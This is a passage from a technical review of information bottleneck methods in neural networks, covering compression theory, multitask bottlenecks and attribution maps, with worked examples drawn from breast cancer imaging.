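where the sum runs over the classes and p(Ω) is the share of images in the subset. Suppose that 10% of scans show cancer, and that 5% of scans contain an obvious mass, 80% of which are malignant. The numerator is 0.8²/0.1 + 0.2²/0.9 − 1 = 5.44 and the denominator is 19, so learning is possible at any β below 0.29. The subset that allows the largest β tends to be big, easy to classify and rich in a class that is rare elsewhere.

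To find such a subset, Wu and colleagues train an ordinary classifier. For each class, they then sort the training images by their predicted probability of belonging to it and search for the run of images that gives the highest threshold. On small colour photographs with 20% label noise, the method predicted a threshold of 0.954, which matched the largest β at which VIB networks beat chance.

Learning starts at this threshold, and a network trained with β just below it may have learned very little. Wu and colleagues suggest that some datasets have several thresholds, with the easiest group of images learned first and harder groups only at lower β. When they analysed the full set of ten digits, the first group to separate was made up of easily recognised 1s. A breast classifier could likewise detect obvious masses at a β that removes the signs of a subtler tumour type, which is why step 4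 records results for each class. VIB can also collapse at a β below the theoretical threshold, because its KL term penalises at least as much information as the code holds.

### When each image has one fixed label

A sweep is meant to reveal a range of compromises between compression and prediction. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that this range vanishes if the image fully determines the label. Because I(X;Z) is at least I(Z;Y), and I(Z;Y) is at most H(Y),

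−I(Z;Y) + β I(X;Z) ≥ −(1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≥ −(1 − β) H(Y).

A code that copies the label reaches this minimum for every β between 0 and 1, so changing β within that range changes the minimum but not which code reaches it.

This is why any β between 0 and 1 selected the tumour code in the four-image example. To see why keeping only part of the label information is never the best choice there, consider a code that copies the tumour label for a randomly chosen fraction α of scans and outputs a blank for the rest. It holds α bits about the image, all of them about the label, so its score is −(1 − β)α. The best α is therefore 1 for any β below 1 and 0 for any β above 1.

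Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the compression term:

−I(Z;Y) + β I(X;Z)².

The penalty for an extra bit now rises with the number of bits already in the code. The partial code's score is −α + βα², which is lowest at α = 1/(2β), or at α = 1 if β is below 0.5. The best codes for the four images then keep the following amounts of information.

| β | Bits kept with the original objective | Bits kept with the squared term |
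|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 |

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested both objectives on handwritten digits, using a network with a two-unit code. With the original objective, they found only three solutions. At β = 0, the code kept about 8 nats of information. At larger values it formed ten tight clusters, one for each digit, and above about 0.45 it collapsed. In theory, it should collapse at β = 1, and they attribute the difference to practical details of the optimisation. With the squared term, the number of clusters fell gradually, from ten at β = 0.05 to six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2.

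The intermediate solutions were not very informative. One three-cluster code put the digits 1 and 7 in separate clusters and the other eight digits in the third, and other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. The partial code in the four-image example is no more informative, because it discards the diagnosis for randomly chosen scans. Both codes are optimal or nearly optimal by the information bottleneck's standard. The squared term therefore controls how much information a code keeps, but a diagnostic network compressed below H(Y) could group diseases in ways that make no medical sense.

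Both this result and the one on noisy labels seem to apply to medical data. Across all patients, a faint shadow is malignant only some of the time, so the image doesn't determine the diagnosis. Within a training set, however, each scan usually appears once with one label, so a network large enough to memorise the scans can treat each label as determined by its scan. Kolchinsky and colleagues also show that labels almost determined by the input produce almost the same behaviour. A smooth curve from a sweep may therefore come more from the looseness of the VIB bound, the limits of the network and the use of held-out data than from a real trade-off in the training set.

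### A sweep on breast cancer data

Dong ran a sweep on molecular data from 875 breast cancer patients, 612 for training and 263 for testing. The network classified each tumour into one of five molecular subtypes. Its inputs were 1,000 measurements of messenger RNA (which reflects how active each gene is), 1,000 of DNA methylation (chemical marks that affect gene activity) and 503 of microRNA (short molecules that regulate genes). Each source had its own encoder, and a VIB layer combined them into a 32-unit code. The label entropy was 1.352 nats.

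At β = 0.0001, the KL bound on the information kept was 66.7 nats. For β between 0.05 and 0.1, it was 2 to 3 nats, and the lower bound on label information peaked at about 0.67 nats. At β = 1, the code collapsed. Dong attributes the peak to regularisation, since a moderate penalty lowered the cross-entropy on the test patients.

The AUC results are less favourable to compression. They are averages over three random seeds from a related experiment in which Dong also removed one source at a time.

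| β | AUC with all sources | AUC lost without messenger RNA | AUC lost without methylation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.179 | 0.019 |
| 0.001 | 0.920 | 0.202 | 0.028 |
| 0.01 | 0.932 | 0.203 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.926 | 0.194 | 0.007 |

The network without a bottleneck penalty had the highest AUC, although with so few test patients a difference of one or two points could be chance. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, whereas cross-entropy also rises when probabilities are overconfident, so a bottleneck penalty can improve one without improving the other. The most information about the subtype that the bottleneck code was proven to hold was 0.67 nats. A plain classifier that used only messenger RNA reached 0.878 nats in cross-validation. These figures come from different splits of the data, but they suggest that the code had already lost useful information at the setting Dong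 calls favourable, or that its decoder failed to use it.

Stronger compression also made the network rely more on a single source. At β = 0.1, removing methylation barely reduced performance, and removing microRNA did not reduce it at any setting. Randomly hiding whole sources during training worked better. With a 30% chance of hiding each source, the AUC was 0.945 and the network relied much less on messenger RNA. When only microRNA was available, that network scored 0.796, compared with 0.668 for a standard bottleneck network. A hospital that often lacks one of its tests would have more reason to adopt this training method than to raise β.

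Dong's other case studies use information estimates to describe data and predictions. In 1,042 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, molecular data provided at least 0.719 nats of information about the tumour type, and adding age and sex raised this only to 0.722. An index of whether the two sources overlap or complement each other was −0.16 with one estimator and +0.04 with another, so even its sign was uncertain. In the breast cancer data, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 93.9% when the more uncertain half of the predictions was excluded. In an Alzheimer's dataset of 150 people, adding a cognitive score and brain volume to a patient's previous dementia rating raised the AUC for predicting the next rating from 0.915 to 0.937.

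### Whether ordinary training compresses anyway

An explicit penalty might be unnecessary if networks already discard irrelevant information during ordinary training. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* that networks do this. They used networks with up to seven small layers and the tanh activation function, whose output lies between −1 and 1. The inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits, each with a synthetic yes-or-no label. To estimate mutual information, they sorted each unit's output into 30 equal bins and counted how often each combination occurred.

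Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that training had two phases. In the shorter first phase, the layers gained information about the label. In the second, which took up most of training, they slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to randomness in gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples. Once the training error is small, the random part of each step outweighs the useful part, and the weights drift in a way that removes irrelevant detail. They believed this was largely why deep learning avoids overfitting.

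Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment with other activation functions. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy report that Saxe's group saw compression only with functions that flatten out at both ends, such as tanh. The same network with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, classified about as well without a compression phase.

The bins partly explain the difference. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, the top bin covers every output above 0.933, which tanh reaches at an input of about 1.7. Inputs of 2 and 5 give tanh outputs of 0.964 and 0.9999, which fall in the same bin and so count as identical in the estimate. ReLU outputs 2 and 5 for the same inputs. As weights grow during training, more tanh outputs move close to −1 or 1, and the estimated information falls even though the outputs still differ.

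*Information Bottleneck* recounts a heated exchange in which one response to Saxe and colleagues was that they "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly".

*Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoids the estimation problem by studying quantised networks, whose units take only a limited set of values, so the mutual information can be calculated exactly.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that neither side had measured changes in mutual information. The true I(X;Z) hardly ever changes in a network without noise, as Amjad and Geiger had also found. For the 4,096 patterns, it was 12 bits (8.3 nats) in every layer throughout training. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the estimated curves flattened towards that value.

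They then added a little Gaussian noise to every hidden unit so that the mutual information could change. On handwritten digits, a network made 51 validation errors with noise of standard deviation 0.1, compared with 50 without noise. In these noisy networks the mutual information sometimes fell during training, and its changes always tracked how tightly the codes of each class clustered. For example, if four equally likely inputs have well-separated codes, the mutual information is 1.39 nats. If three of them belong to one class and their codes merge, it drops to 0.56 nats.

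Goldfeld and colleagues found the same clustering in networks without noise, and showed that binned estimates measure it. The earlier experiments had therefore detected a real geometric effect, not a loss of information. Goldfeld and colleagues also presented evidence that compression may not cause good generalisation.

Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fits the bins to each layer's range of activity and finds compression in ReLU networks too, though only compression in the last layer is associated with generalisation. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* cites work by Gabrié and colleagues in which ReLU networks compress if the input contains irrelevant information. It also cites a 2023 analysis that found both phases in the image classifier VGG16. *To Compress or Not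 to Compress* (2023) calls the results inconsistent and notes that Saxe and colleagues found compression unnecessary for generalisation in deep linear networks.

### Evidence from language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They used copies of models from the open OLMo2 family, saved during training. To estimate information, they scaled every internal code to the same length, compared its direction with a set of random directions, and measured how evenly the codes spread over those random directions.

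The version with 7 billion parameters first gained information about the following text, then began losing information about the preceding text when its prediction error levelled off. The 32-billion version behaved similarly. The 1-billion version completed the first phase but didn't compress meaningfully afterwards, which suggests that a model needs a certain size to compress data this complex.

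Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks. The ratio of output information to input information correlated with average performance (0.52), while output information alone showed almost no correlation (0.08). The ratio predicted results in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in following instructions.

These results make it harder to dismiss the two phases as a quirk of tiny tanh networks, but they don't establish what information the models lose. Conklin and colleagues say their figures are estimates for a particular sample of text and may differ from the true entropy. Their method is a softened form of binning, so Goldfeld and colleagues' point about clustering probably applies to it too. The correlations also don't show whether compression improves a model or better training produces both compression and better performance.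 The smallest model's failure to compress may be a useful warning for a breast classifier trained on a few thousand scans, but the tasks are very different.

### What compression can guarantee

Tishby and Zaslavsky's bound on overfitting grew exponentially with the number of bits in the code. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a much tighter one. It limits the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's average loss on new data and on its n training examples. For an encoder fixed in advance, the gap is at most of order

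√((I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Only information beyond the label counts against the network. With 1,000 training images and a 10-bit code that includes 1 bit of diagnosis, the expression comes to 0.1, whereas the older one gave about 65. The constants are still unknown in practice, so 0.1 is not a forecast of the actual gap.

Most encoders learn from the same images as the rest of the network, and then a small code is not enough. An encoder could memorise the training set, output the correct label for each memorised scan and output "benign" for all others. Its code would hold at most 1 bit, yet it would miss every new cancer. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore add a second quantity, the information that the encoder's weights hold about the training set S:

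√((I(X;Z|Y) + I(encoder;S) + 1) / n).

A noisy encoder such as VIB's adds a term for the randomness of its codes. VIB's penalty acts on the code and doesn't directly limit what the weights memorise.

The theorem assumes a bounded loss, a finite number of possible inputs and encoders (true of any digital computer), and training examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the new data. Several scans of one patient are not independent. A hospital with a different scanner supplies data from a different distribution, so the bound does not apply to a compressed network's performance there.

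Kawaguchi and colleagues tested the theory on 540 image classifiers trained without an information penalty. The smallest estimated I(X;Z) across a network's layers correlated at 0.72 with the generalisation gap in loss. A measure combining the information Z keeps about the input beyond the label with the encoder's information about the training set correlated at 0.85. In a smaller test, they held the estimated I(X;Z) of 216 networks roughly constant, and the best combined measure had a correlation of only 0.41. They conclude that controlling the bottleneck is one way to limit generalisation error but not a necessary one. This contradicts Tishby and Zaslavsky's claim that compression is necessary.

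### What this means for adding a penalty

Training compresses the code in some networks but not in others, so a team that wants a compressed code cannot rely on ordinary training to produce one. The team also cannot verify compression in a network without noise, because estimates of the information in the code mostly reflect clustering there. A noisy encoder with a KL penalty provides a valid upper bound on that information, which matters if an explanation depends on how many bits each part of an image contributes.

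The case for using a penalty to improve accuracy is weaker. Ordinary classifiers already tend to group the codes of each class, so the penalty may have little to improve, as in Dong's AUC results. A fair test would compare the chosen β with β = 0 in the same noisy architecture, and with dropout or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) tuned just as carefully.

In another experiment with 216 small networks, Kawaguchi and colleagues found that measured compression predicted the generalisation gap less well once training included an explicit bottleneck penalty. Without the penalty, a compressed code may be a sign that the network has found a simple rule, but a penalised network can lower the measured quantity directly, whether or not it has found one. Two breast classifiers with the same KL term can therefore perform very differently on new patients, so choosing between them requires testing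 on held-out scans, including some from hospitals that supplied no training data.

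## Sharing one bottleneck among several tasks

A network such as MIB-Net has to predict both a diagnosis and an outline from the same image, so its objective needs a prediction term for each. The usual extension gives every task t a weight wₜ and keeps a single compression term:

−Σ wₜ I(Z;Yₜ) + β I(X;Z).

In the variational loss, each task has its own decoder qₜ and its own cross-entropy, while the KL term stays as it was:

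−Σ wₜ log qₜ(yₜ|z) + β KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)).

All the decoders can take one shared code Z as input. Alternatively, each task can have its own code Zₜ and KL term, even if the codes come from the same early layers. A third option is for the encoder to compute a shared Z and derive a noisier Zₜ from it for each task, which allows strong compression for one task and weak compression for another.

### What a code for diagnosis leaves out

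A code that is minimal for diagnosis discards the tumour's position and shape, apart from what the diagnosis implies about them, so a decoder can't draw an outline from it. An outline also takes far more information to specify than a diagnosis. A benign-or-malignant label holds at most 1 bit, but locating the tumour's centre among the 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 image takes up to 16 bits, and describing its shape takes additional bits.

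Suppose that every image shows one lesion, which is equally likely to be benign or malignant and equally likely to lie in any quarter of the image. Diagnosis then carries 1 bit of information and position carries 2, and the two are independent. At β = 0.2, the possible shared codes compare as follows.

| What Z records | Bits kept | Objective with weights 1 and 0.1 | Objective with weights 1 and 0.5 |
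|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and position | 3 | −1 − 0.2 + 0.6 = −0.6 | −1 − 1 + 0.6 = −1.4 |
| Diagnosis only | 1 | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 | −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 |
| Position only | 2 | −0.2 + 0.4 = 0.2 | −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each bit the code keeps about a task lowers the objective by that task's weight and raises it by β. With β at 0.2 and a position weight of 0.1, keeping a bit about position raises the objective by more than it lowers it, so the best code discards position altogether. A position weight above 0.2 would make the best code keep position. A β below 0.1 would too, but it would also weaken the compression for diagnosis.

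A separate position code with a weight of 0.1 and a β of 0.2 still collapses, but giving each code its own β fixes this. With a β of 0.05, the position code scores −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, which beats a constant, while the diagnosis code can keep a β of 0.2. Splitting the code also keeps position information out of the diagnosis decoder. A shared code gives that decoder 2 irrelevant bits, which could become a shortcut if most malignant tumours in the training set happened to lie in one quarter.

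Real segmentation is more complicated because decoders usually predict each pixel separately, so one bit can help with thousands of predictions. If the lesion fills its quarter of the image, each pixel starts with 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and the 2 bits of position remove it everywhere. With a segmentation loss averaged over pixels and a task weight of 1, each bit of position reduces the loss by about 0.41. A bit that settles only ten uncertain pixels on the lesion's edge reduces it by 10/65,536, or 0.00015, which is less than the penalty for keeping that bit even when β is only 0.001. A shared bottleneck could therefore keep the position and blur the outline. Summing the loss over pixels instead of averaging it multiplies the segmentation weight by 65,536, which can be enough to preserve the edge.

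### How many bits the tasks need together

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, proved a limit on what a shared code can do for all its tasks combined. If I(X;Z) is at most C, then

Σ I(Z;Yₜ) ≤ C + TC.

Here TC is the total correlation of the labels, ΣH(Yₜ) − H(Y₁,…,Y_T), which measures how much they overlap. It is zero for diagnosis and position in the example, so a code needs all 3 bits to serve both tasks fully. Suppose instead that the second task is to identify whether the lesion's edge is irregular. If half of all lesions have irregular edges and irregularity matches malignancy 90% of the time, TC is 0.53 bits. A 1-bit code can then provide at most 1.53 bits in total across the two tasks, and copying the diagnosis achieves this maximum.

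For independent tasks that each need b bits, the required capacity grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Khan concludes that negative transfer, in which adding a task worsens performance on the others, is sometimes unavoidable however well the network trains. Private codes relax the limit by adding their own capacities to C. The limit matters only when compression leaves too few bits, which is more likely with outlines than with a handful of yes-or-no labels.

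The bits in these examples all have a fixed value, but in practice the first few bits about a task usually help more than later ones. Stiles and Wornell (2026), in *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint*, worked out the consequences for Gaussian data. If a code already holds r bits about a quantity, a little more information about it lowers the weighted loss at a rate, per bit, of

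w h 2^(−2r) / (1 + h 2^(−2r)),

where h is the task's signal-to-noise ratio, meaning how precisely the image determines the answer. At first the value of a bit is close to the weight w. Later it depends on precision too.

They tested this on dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes. One task was to predict a shape's horizontal position, with a weight of 0.75 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 16. The other was to predict its vertical position, with a weight of 0.25 and a ratio of 256. By the formula, a bit of information about horizontal position is initially worth 0.71 and a bit about vertical position 0.25. Both values fall to 0.22 once the code holds 2.65 bits about each position, so beyond a total of 5.3 bits the code should preserve vertical position better. In VIB networks trained over a range of β, the order reversed at about 5.26 bits, and it did so with all three random seeds. Swapping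 the two tasks' roles reversed the effect.

Diagnosis and segmentation may form a similar pair, with diagnosis as the coarse, heavily weighted task and segmentation as the fine, lightly weighted one. A β that barely affects diagnostic AUC could then remove most of the detail in the outline, so a sweep over β should record both AUC and segmentation quality. Stiles and Wornell built their pair of tasks deliberately and leave open how common such reversals are.

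### Learned task weights

Qian, Chen and Gechter (2020), in *Multi-Task Variational Information Bottleneck*, combined one shared bottleneck with weights that the network learns. Their model, MTVIB, encodes an image as 256 means and standard deviations, draws a code, and passes it to a separate decoder for each task. Its loss is

Σ [Eₖ/σₖ² + log σₖ] + β KL(p(z|x)‖r(z)),

where Eₖ is the cross-entropy of task k and σₖ is a learned number that represents the task's uncertainty. (These σₖ have nothing to do with the noise in the code.) A large σₖ reduces the task's weight, and the term log σₖ stops the network from making every σₖ enormous.

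For a fixed cross-entropy Eₖ, the best σₖ² is 2Eₖ, so the weight settles at 1/(2Eₖ). A task with a cross-entropy of 0.25 nats gets a weight of 2, and one with 1 nat gets 0.5. The effective compression for each task is β divided by its weight, so it is four times as strong for the harder task. Learned weights can therefore make a difficult task the first to disappear from the bottleneck. Qian and colleagues set β to 0.001, which leaves a wide margin for ordinary classification.

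They used three datasets. MultiMNIST overlays two handwritten digits in each image, MultiFashionMNIST does the same with items of clothing, and MTFL has photographs of faces with four labels each. MTVIB's average accuracies were 94.35%, 85.37% and 74.18%, about the same as those of the comparison models. The team then attacked the models with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in whichever direction increases the loss. As the shifts grew from 0.05 to 0.3, MTVIB kept more of its accuracy than the other multitask networks.

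One of those networks also learned its task weights from uncertainty but had no bottleneck, so the weighting alone can't explain MTVIB's advantage over it. The advantage must come from something introduced with the bottleneck, but without a run at β = 0, the effect of the KL penalty can't be separated from that of the noise or the architecture. The comparison also lacks a multitask bottleneck with fixed task weights, so it can't show whether learning those weights improves a network that already has a bottleneck.

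Later work suggests that the bottleneck does little to improve accuracy when there are no attacks. *An Information-theoretic Multi-task Representation Learning Framework for Natural Language Understanding* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares MTVIB with rival methods on six tasks that classify tweets, for example by emotion or irony, with each method built on the pretrained language models BERT and RoBERTa. The average scores, out of 100, were as follows.

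| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with 20% of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, no bottleneck | 65.62 | 66.17 | 62.43 |
| Learned weights, no bottleneck | 66.97 | 67.11 | 61.78 |
| MTVIB | 65.80 | 67.14 | 60.00 |

With RoBERTa, learned weights alone gave almost all of the improvement, and with BERT they did better without the bottleneck. The small-data result is more worrying for medicine, because the compressed model did worst when data were scarce. Yet *Compression-Based Regularization with an Application to Multi-Task Learning* (2017) found that the best number of bits to keep rises with training set size, which implies that small datasets call for stronger compression. Tweets differ from scans, but a team with a few hundred mammograms shouldn't assume that a shared bottleneck will help.

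### Compressing each task's code

Hu and colleagues argue that compressing a shared code is the mistake, because information that is redundant for one task may be essential to another. Their own method, InfoMTL, rewards information in the shared code and penalises it only in the task codes:

maximise Σ [I(Zₜ;Yₜ) − β I(X;Zₜ)] + α I(X;Z).

To raise I(X;Z), InfoMTL encodes each text twice with different dropout and trains the network to match the two codes to each other among the codes of other texts. It scored 67.51 with BERT, 68.50 with RoBERTa and 64.83 with RoBERTa on a fifth of the data. With BERT, adding only the task-specific compression raised the equal-weights score by 0.39 points, while adding only the term that preserves information raised it by 1.40. With RoBERTa, each raised it by about 1.4. The drawback for a hospital is that a rich shared code also preserves details such as the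 make of scanner, so only the task codes can protect against them.

A rich shared code also needs capacity. Stiles and Wornell trained one code to predict five attributes of faces in photographs and another to reconstruct the input features, then tested both on four other attributes. The attribute-trained code did better with few bits, but the reconstruction code overtook it at about 17 bits with one compression method and 21 with another.

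Machado de Freitas, Berg and colleagues (2022), in *Compressed Hierarchical Representations for Multi-Task Learning and Task Clustering*, had already left the shared code unpenalised. Their encoder computes a noiseless Z, and each task j receives a noisy copy,

Wⱼ = Z + Nⱼ.

The network learns how much noise to add to each unit for each task. If a unit doesn't help with a task, adding heavy noise to it for that task lowers the KL term without making predictions worse. The learned noise levels therefore show which units each task relies on.

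Average accuracy over the four face tasks in MTFL fell from 77.8% without noise to 76.7% with noise but no penalty, and to 76.4% at β = 0.0001. Machado de Freitas and colleagues write that mild compression improves generalisation, but in their results it helped on only two of the four tasks compared with β = 0. At β = 0.1, their method and their reimplementation of MTVIB both scored 90.4% on detecting glasses and 59.8% on head pose. These are probably the shares of the most common classes, which would mean that both models predicted the same class for every image on those tasks.

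The claim about interpretability rests on a different experiment with handwritten digits. Each task was to recognise a few chosen digits and label all others "none". With a four-unit code, the tasks for the digits 2, 9, 4 and 2, 9, 0 relied mainly on one pair of units, and those for 8, 7, 3 and 8, 7, 5 relied mainly on the other pair. The team repeated a similar test 50 times with different digits and counted a run as a success if tasks that shared digits always had more similar noise levels than tasks that did not. The success rate was 96% at β = 0.1 and 68% at β = 0.01. When they fixed the noise while training the encoder and learned the noise levels afterwards, the rates fell to 32% and 56%.

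In a separate sweep, this clustering appeared only at settings that reduced average accuracy by at least 9.3%. The paper's abstract suggests that individual dimensions may be interpretable from a task-specific perspective, but its discussion states that "an interpretation of individual dimensions has so far eluded us". The noise levels show which tasks use a unit, but not what the unit represents. In a network for breast scans, they might show that diagnosis and segmentation share a unit, but a radiologist couldn't tell from them whether it encodes an irregular edge or the brightness of the scan.

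### Bottlenecks at several layers

A network can also have several bottlenecks in sequence, as Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed. In *Markov Information Bottleneck to Improve Information Flow in Stochastic Neural Networks*, Nguyen and Choi (2019) gave every layer its own objective and presented a theorem on when these objectives conflict. The theorem applies when the image does not fully determine the label and a code Z₂ is computed only from an earlier code Z₁. According to the theorem, no network minimises both codes' objectives unless Z₂ is independent of Z₁ or keeps all the information Z₁ contains about the image and label.

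As stated, the theorem is too strong. Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz had already proved in *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) that the optima can coexist in a simple binary case. Suppose half of all images show a suspicious sign, and its presence or absence matches the diagnosis 90% of the time. A code that copies the sign but flips 5% of the copies at random is optimal at a β of about 0.49. Randomly flipping 10% of that code gives a second code that differs from the sign in 14% of cases and is optimal at a β of about 0.58. The second code is computed entirely from the first, is not independent of it, and holds less information. Nguyen and Choi derive an equation in which only one side depends on how Z₂ is computed, and they treat this as a contradiction, but the two sides can still be equal at particular settings.

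In *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023) showed that for a single target the optima are also compatible when image and label are jointly Gaussian, or when the image fully determines the label. In other small examples, they measured how much information a more compressed optimal code held that a less compressed one lacked. The maximum was typically about 1% of the information the two codes held together, and never above 5.4%. Conflict between layers with the same target may therefore be a minor problem, although nobody has shown this for networks of realistic size.

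In practice, Nguyen and Choi minimise a weighted sum of the layers' losses. On handwritten digits, this produced fewer errors than either VIB's single bottleneck or the same noisy network without compression. Training the layers one at a time produced more errors than leaving compression out.

The conflict is much more serious when layers have different targets. Yang and colleagues proved this for two independent targets, such as diagnosis and position in the earlier example. A first layer that is optimal for diagnosis holds only the 1 bit that gives the diagnosis, so no later layer can recover the position. The first layer has to carry all 3 bits if later layers are to predict both targets. In a breast network, the segmentation branch should therefore start before any layer compressed for diagnosis alone, or that layer must also carry the information needed for segmentation.

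## Getting an explanation out of a bottleneck

A radiologist learns nothing from a code made of 256 noisy numbers, however few bits it holds. Paranjape and colleagues avoided this problem by building the code out of sentences, and the same idea works for other data as long as the bottleneck is applied to units that people already understand. These units can be regions in an image, words or sentences in a text, or named measurements such as age or heart rate in a patient's record.

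Methods also differ in when they add the bottleneck. Post hoc methods start from a finished model and look for the information it needs, either by inserting a bottleneck into it or by training a second model to imitate it. Built-in methods train the model with the bottleneck in place, so every prediction passes through it.

### Noise on a feature map

The middle layers of a convolutional network turn an image into a feature map, a grid with many numbers, or channels, at each location. Each location draws on the pixels around it, so the grid keeps the layout of the image. In *Restricting the Flow*, Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020) add noise to this grid in a trained network and look for places where noise can replace the signal without harming the prediction. The result is an attribution map, which shows how much each region of the image contributed to the prediction.

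If R is the original activation at one location and channel, the next layer receives

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε.

Here ε is noise with this feature's usual mean and variance, and the mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 noise replaces it entirely. Matching the feature's mean and variance keeps the input to later layers close to what they received in training.

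The information cost is the KL divergence between the distribution of Z and that of the pure noise. Let r be the standardised activation, meaning the number of standard deviations by which R differs from its average. The cost is then

½[λ²r² + (1 − λ)² − 1 − ln (1 − λ)²] nats.

For r = 1 and λ = 0.8, this is ½(0.64 + 0.04 − 1 + 3.22) = 1.45 nats, or 2.09 bits. Lowering λ to 0.5 reduces it to 0.44 nats, and at λ = 0 it is zero. An activation exactly at its average still gives 1.13 nats at λ = 0.8, because the signal reaching the next layer still indicates fairly precisely that the value is average. Summing these values over all channels at a location gives its score, and resizing the grid of scores to the size of the image gives the map.

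Schulz and colleagues choose the mixing weights by minimising the cross-entropy for a chosen class plus β times the total cost. The network's own weights stay fixed. They offer two versions:

- The per-image version starts with every λ at about 0.993, so that almost nothing is lost, and adjusts the weights in ten steps of gradient descent. Each step uses ten copies of the image with different noise, so one map takes 100 runs of the network. A slight blur on the mixing weights prevents a grid pattern, which otherwise appears because some layers skip part of their input.
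- The learned version trains a small second network on the whole training set to predict the mixing weights from feature maps at several depths. A new image then needs only one pass.

They tested both versions on everyday photographs. One test used 11,849 images with a box drawn around the object and measured the fraction of the highest-scored pixels that fell inside the box. With ResNet-50, the per-image version scored 0.620 and the learned version 0.484, compared with 0.468 for the best earlier method and 0.167 for random scores.

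A second test replaced tiles of the image with a constant value, once starting with the most important tiles and once with the least important, and measured the gap between the two curves. The per-image version barely led the best earlier method with small tiles (0.572 against 0.565) and fell slightly behind with larger ones (0.571 against 0.577). Its big lead is in the test that scores a map by how well it covers the object. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, an accurate map should score badly on that test.

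### What a score near zero bits guarantees

The penalty is an upper bound on the information that gets through the bottleneck, so a score of zero means that no information from that location gets through. If the network still predicts the right class, that information wasn't necessary for the prediction. Schulz and colleagues present this guarantee as an advantage over earlier attribution methods, which can't establish that a region with a low score is unused by the network.

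The guarantee means only that the network doesn't need the region. Schulz and colleagues note that the network may still use it when no noise is added. They also warn that the per-image version may discard some of the evidence when an image contains several examples of the same object. Suppose a mammogram shows two malignant masses and either would be enough for the diagnosis. The objective penalizes the extra information from keeping both, so one mass can end up with a score near zero, and a physician who read the map as a list of findings would miss it.

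Small scores also add up. A background of 700 locations at 0.01 bits each can carry up to 7 bits, more than enough for a yes-or-no diagnosis. And since neighbouring locations draw on overlapping pixels, noise at one location doesn't remove all the network's information about the pixels beneath it.

A bigger problem is that fitting the mask changes how the network behaves. ResNet-50 chose the correct class for 76.0% of images without a bottleneck, and for 98.4% with the per-image bottleneck at the recommended β. Schulz and colleagues explain that the mask is fitted using the correct class, so it suppresses evidence against that class. If a network wrongly calls a malignant tumour benign, a map fitted to "malignant" shows what could have supported that diagnosis and leaves out whatever led the network to the wrong one. The mask could also pass information about the correct class to the network.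 The learned version has no access to the correct class of a new image, and its accuracy at the same β fell to 66.0%.

A claim that a region supplied 3 bits is hard to interpret without knowing β. Schulz and colleagues describe bits as an absolute scale for comparing regions, images and models, but in their own results the average information per activation fell from 0.248 to 0.098 when β rose tenfold, while accuracy stayed above 98%.

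The map also depends on the layer where the method is applied. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied the method at different depths of vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and pass information between them. For one photograph, the map from an early layer highlighted a barrel, and maps from two deeper layers highlighted the top and the bottom of the wheels. No layer consistently gave the best map. Combining maps from several layers helped only on images that the model classified with high confidence.

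Hong and colleagues' method, CoIBA, adds noise at several layers at once and gives each patch a single mixing weight shared across those layers. A patch then gets a low score only if it is unnecessary at every chosen layer. They report that this improves faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used.

### Image-text models and the narrowing method

Hospital images often come with a written report instead of a simple label. Models such as CLIP learn from pairs of images and captions. They turn each image and each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and measure how well the two match by cosine similarity, which is highest when the vectors point in the same direction. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (Wang, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) adapts the noise method to these models. The adapted method,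 M2IB, replaces the class label with the text, so it keeps the parts of an image needed to match the caption. It can also score the words of the caption against the image. The paper's datasets include chest X-rays paired with descriptions of the findings.

*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this approach. Random noise makes the map vary from run to run, and the result depends heavily on β. Because KL divergence is never negative, the map also can't mark a region that counts against the match. In one of the paper's examples, the M2IB map for a dog also highlights the face of a cat.

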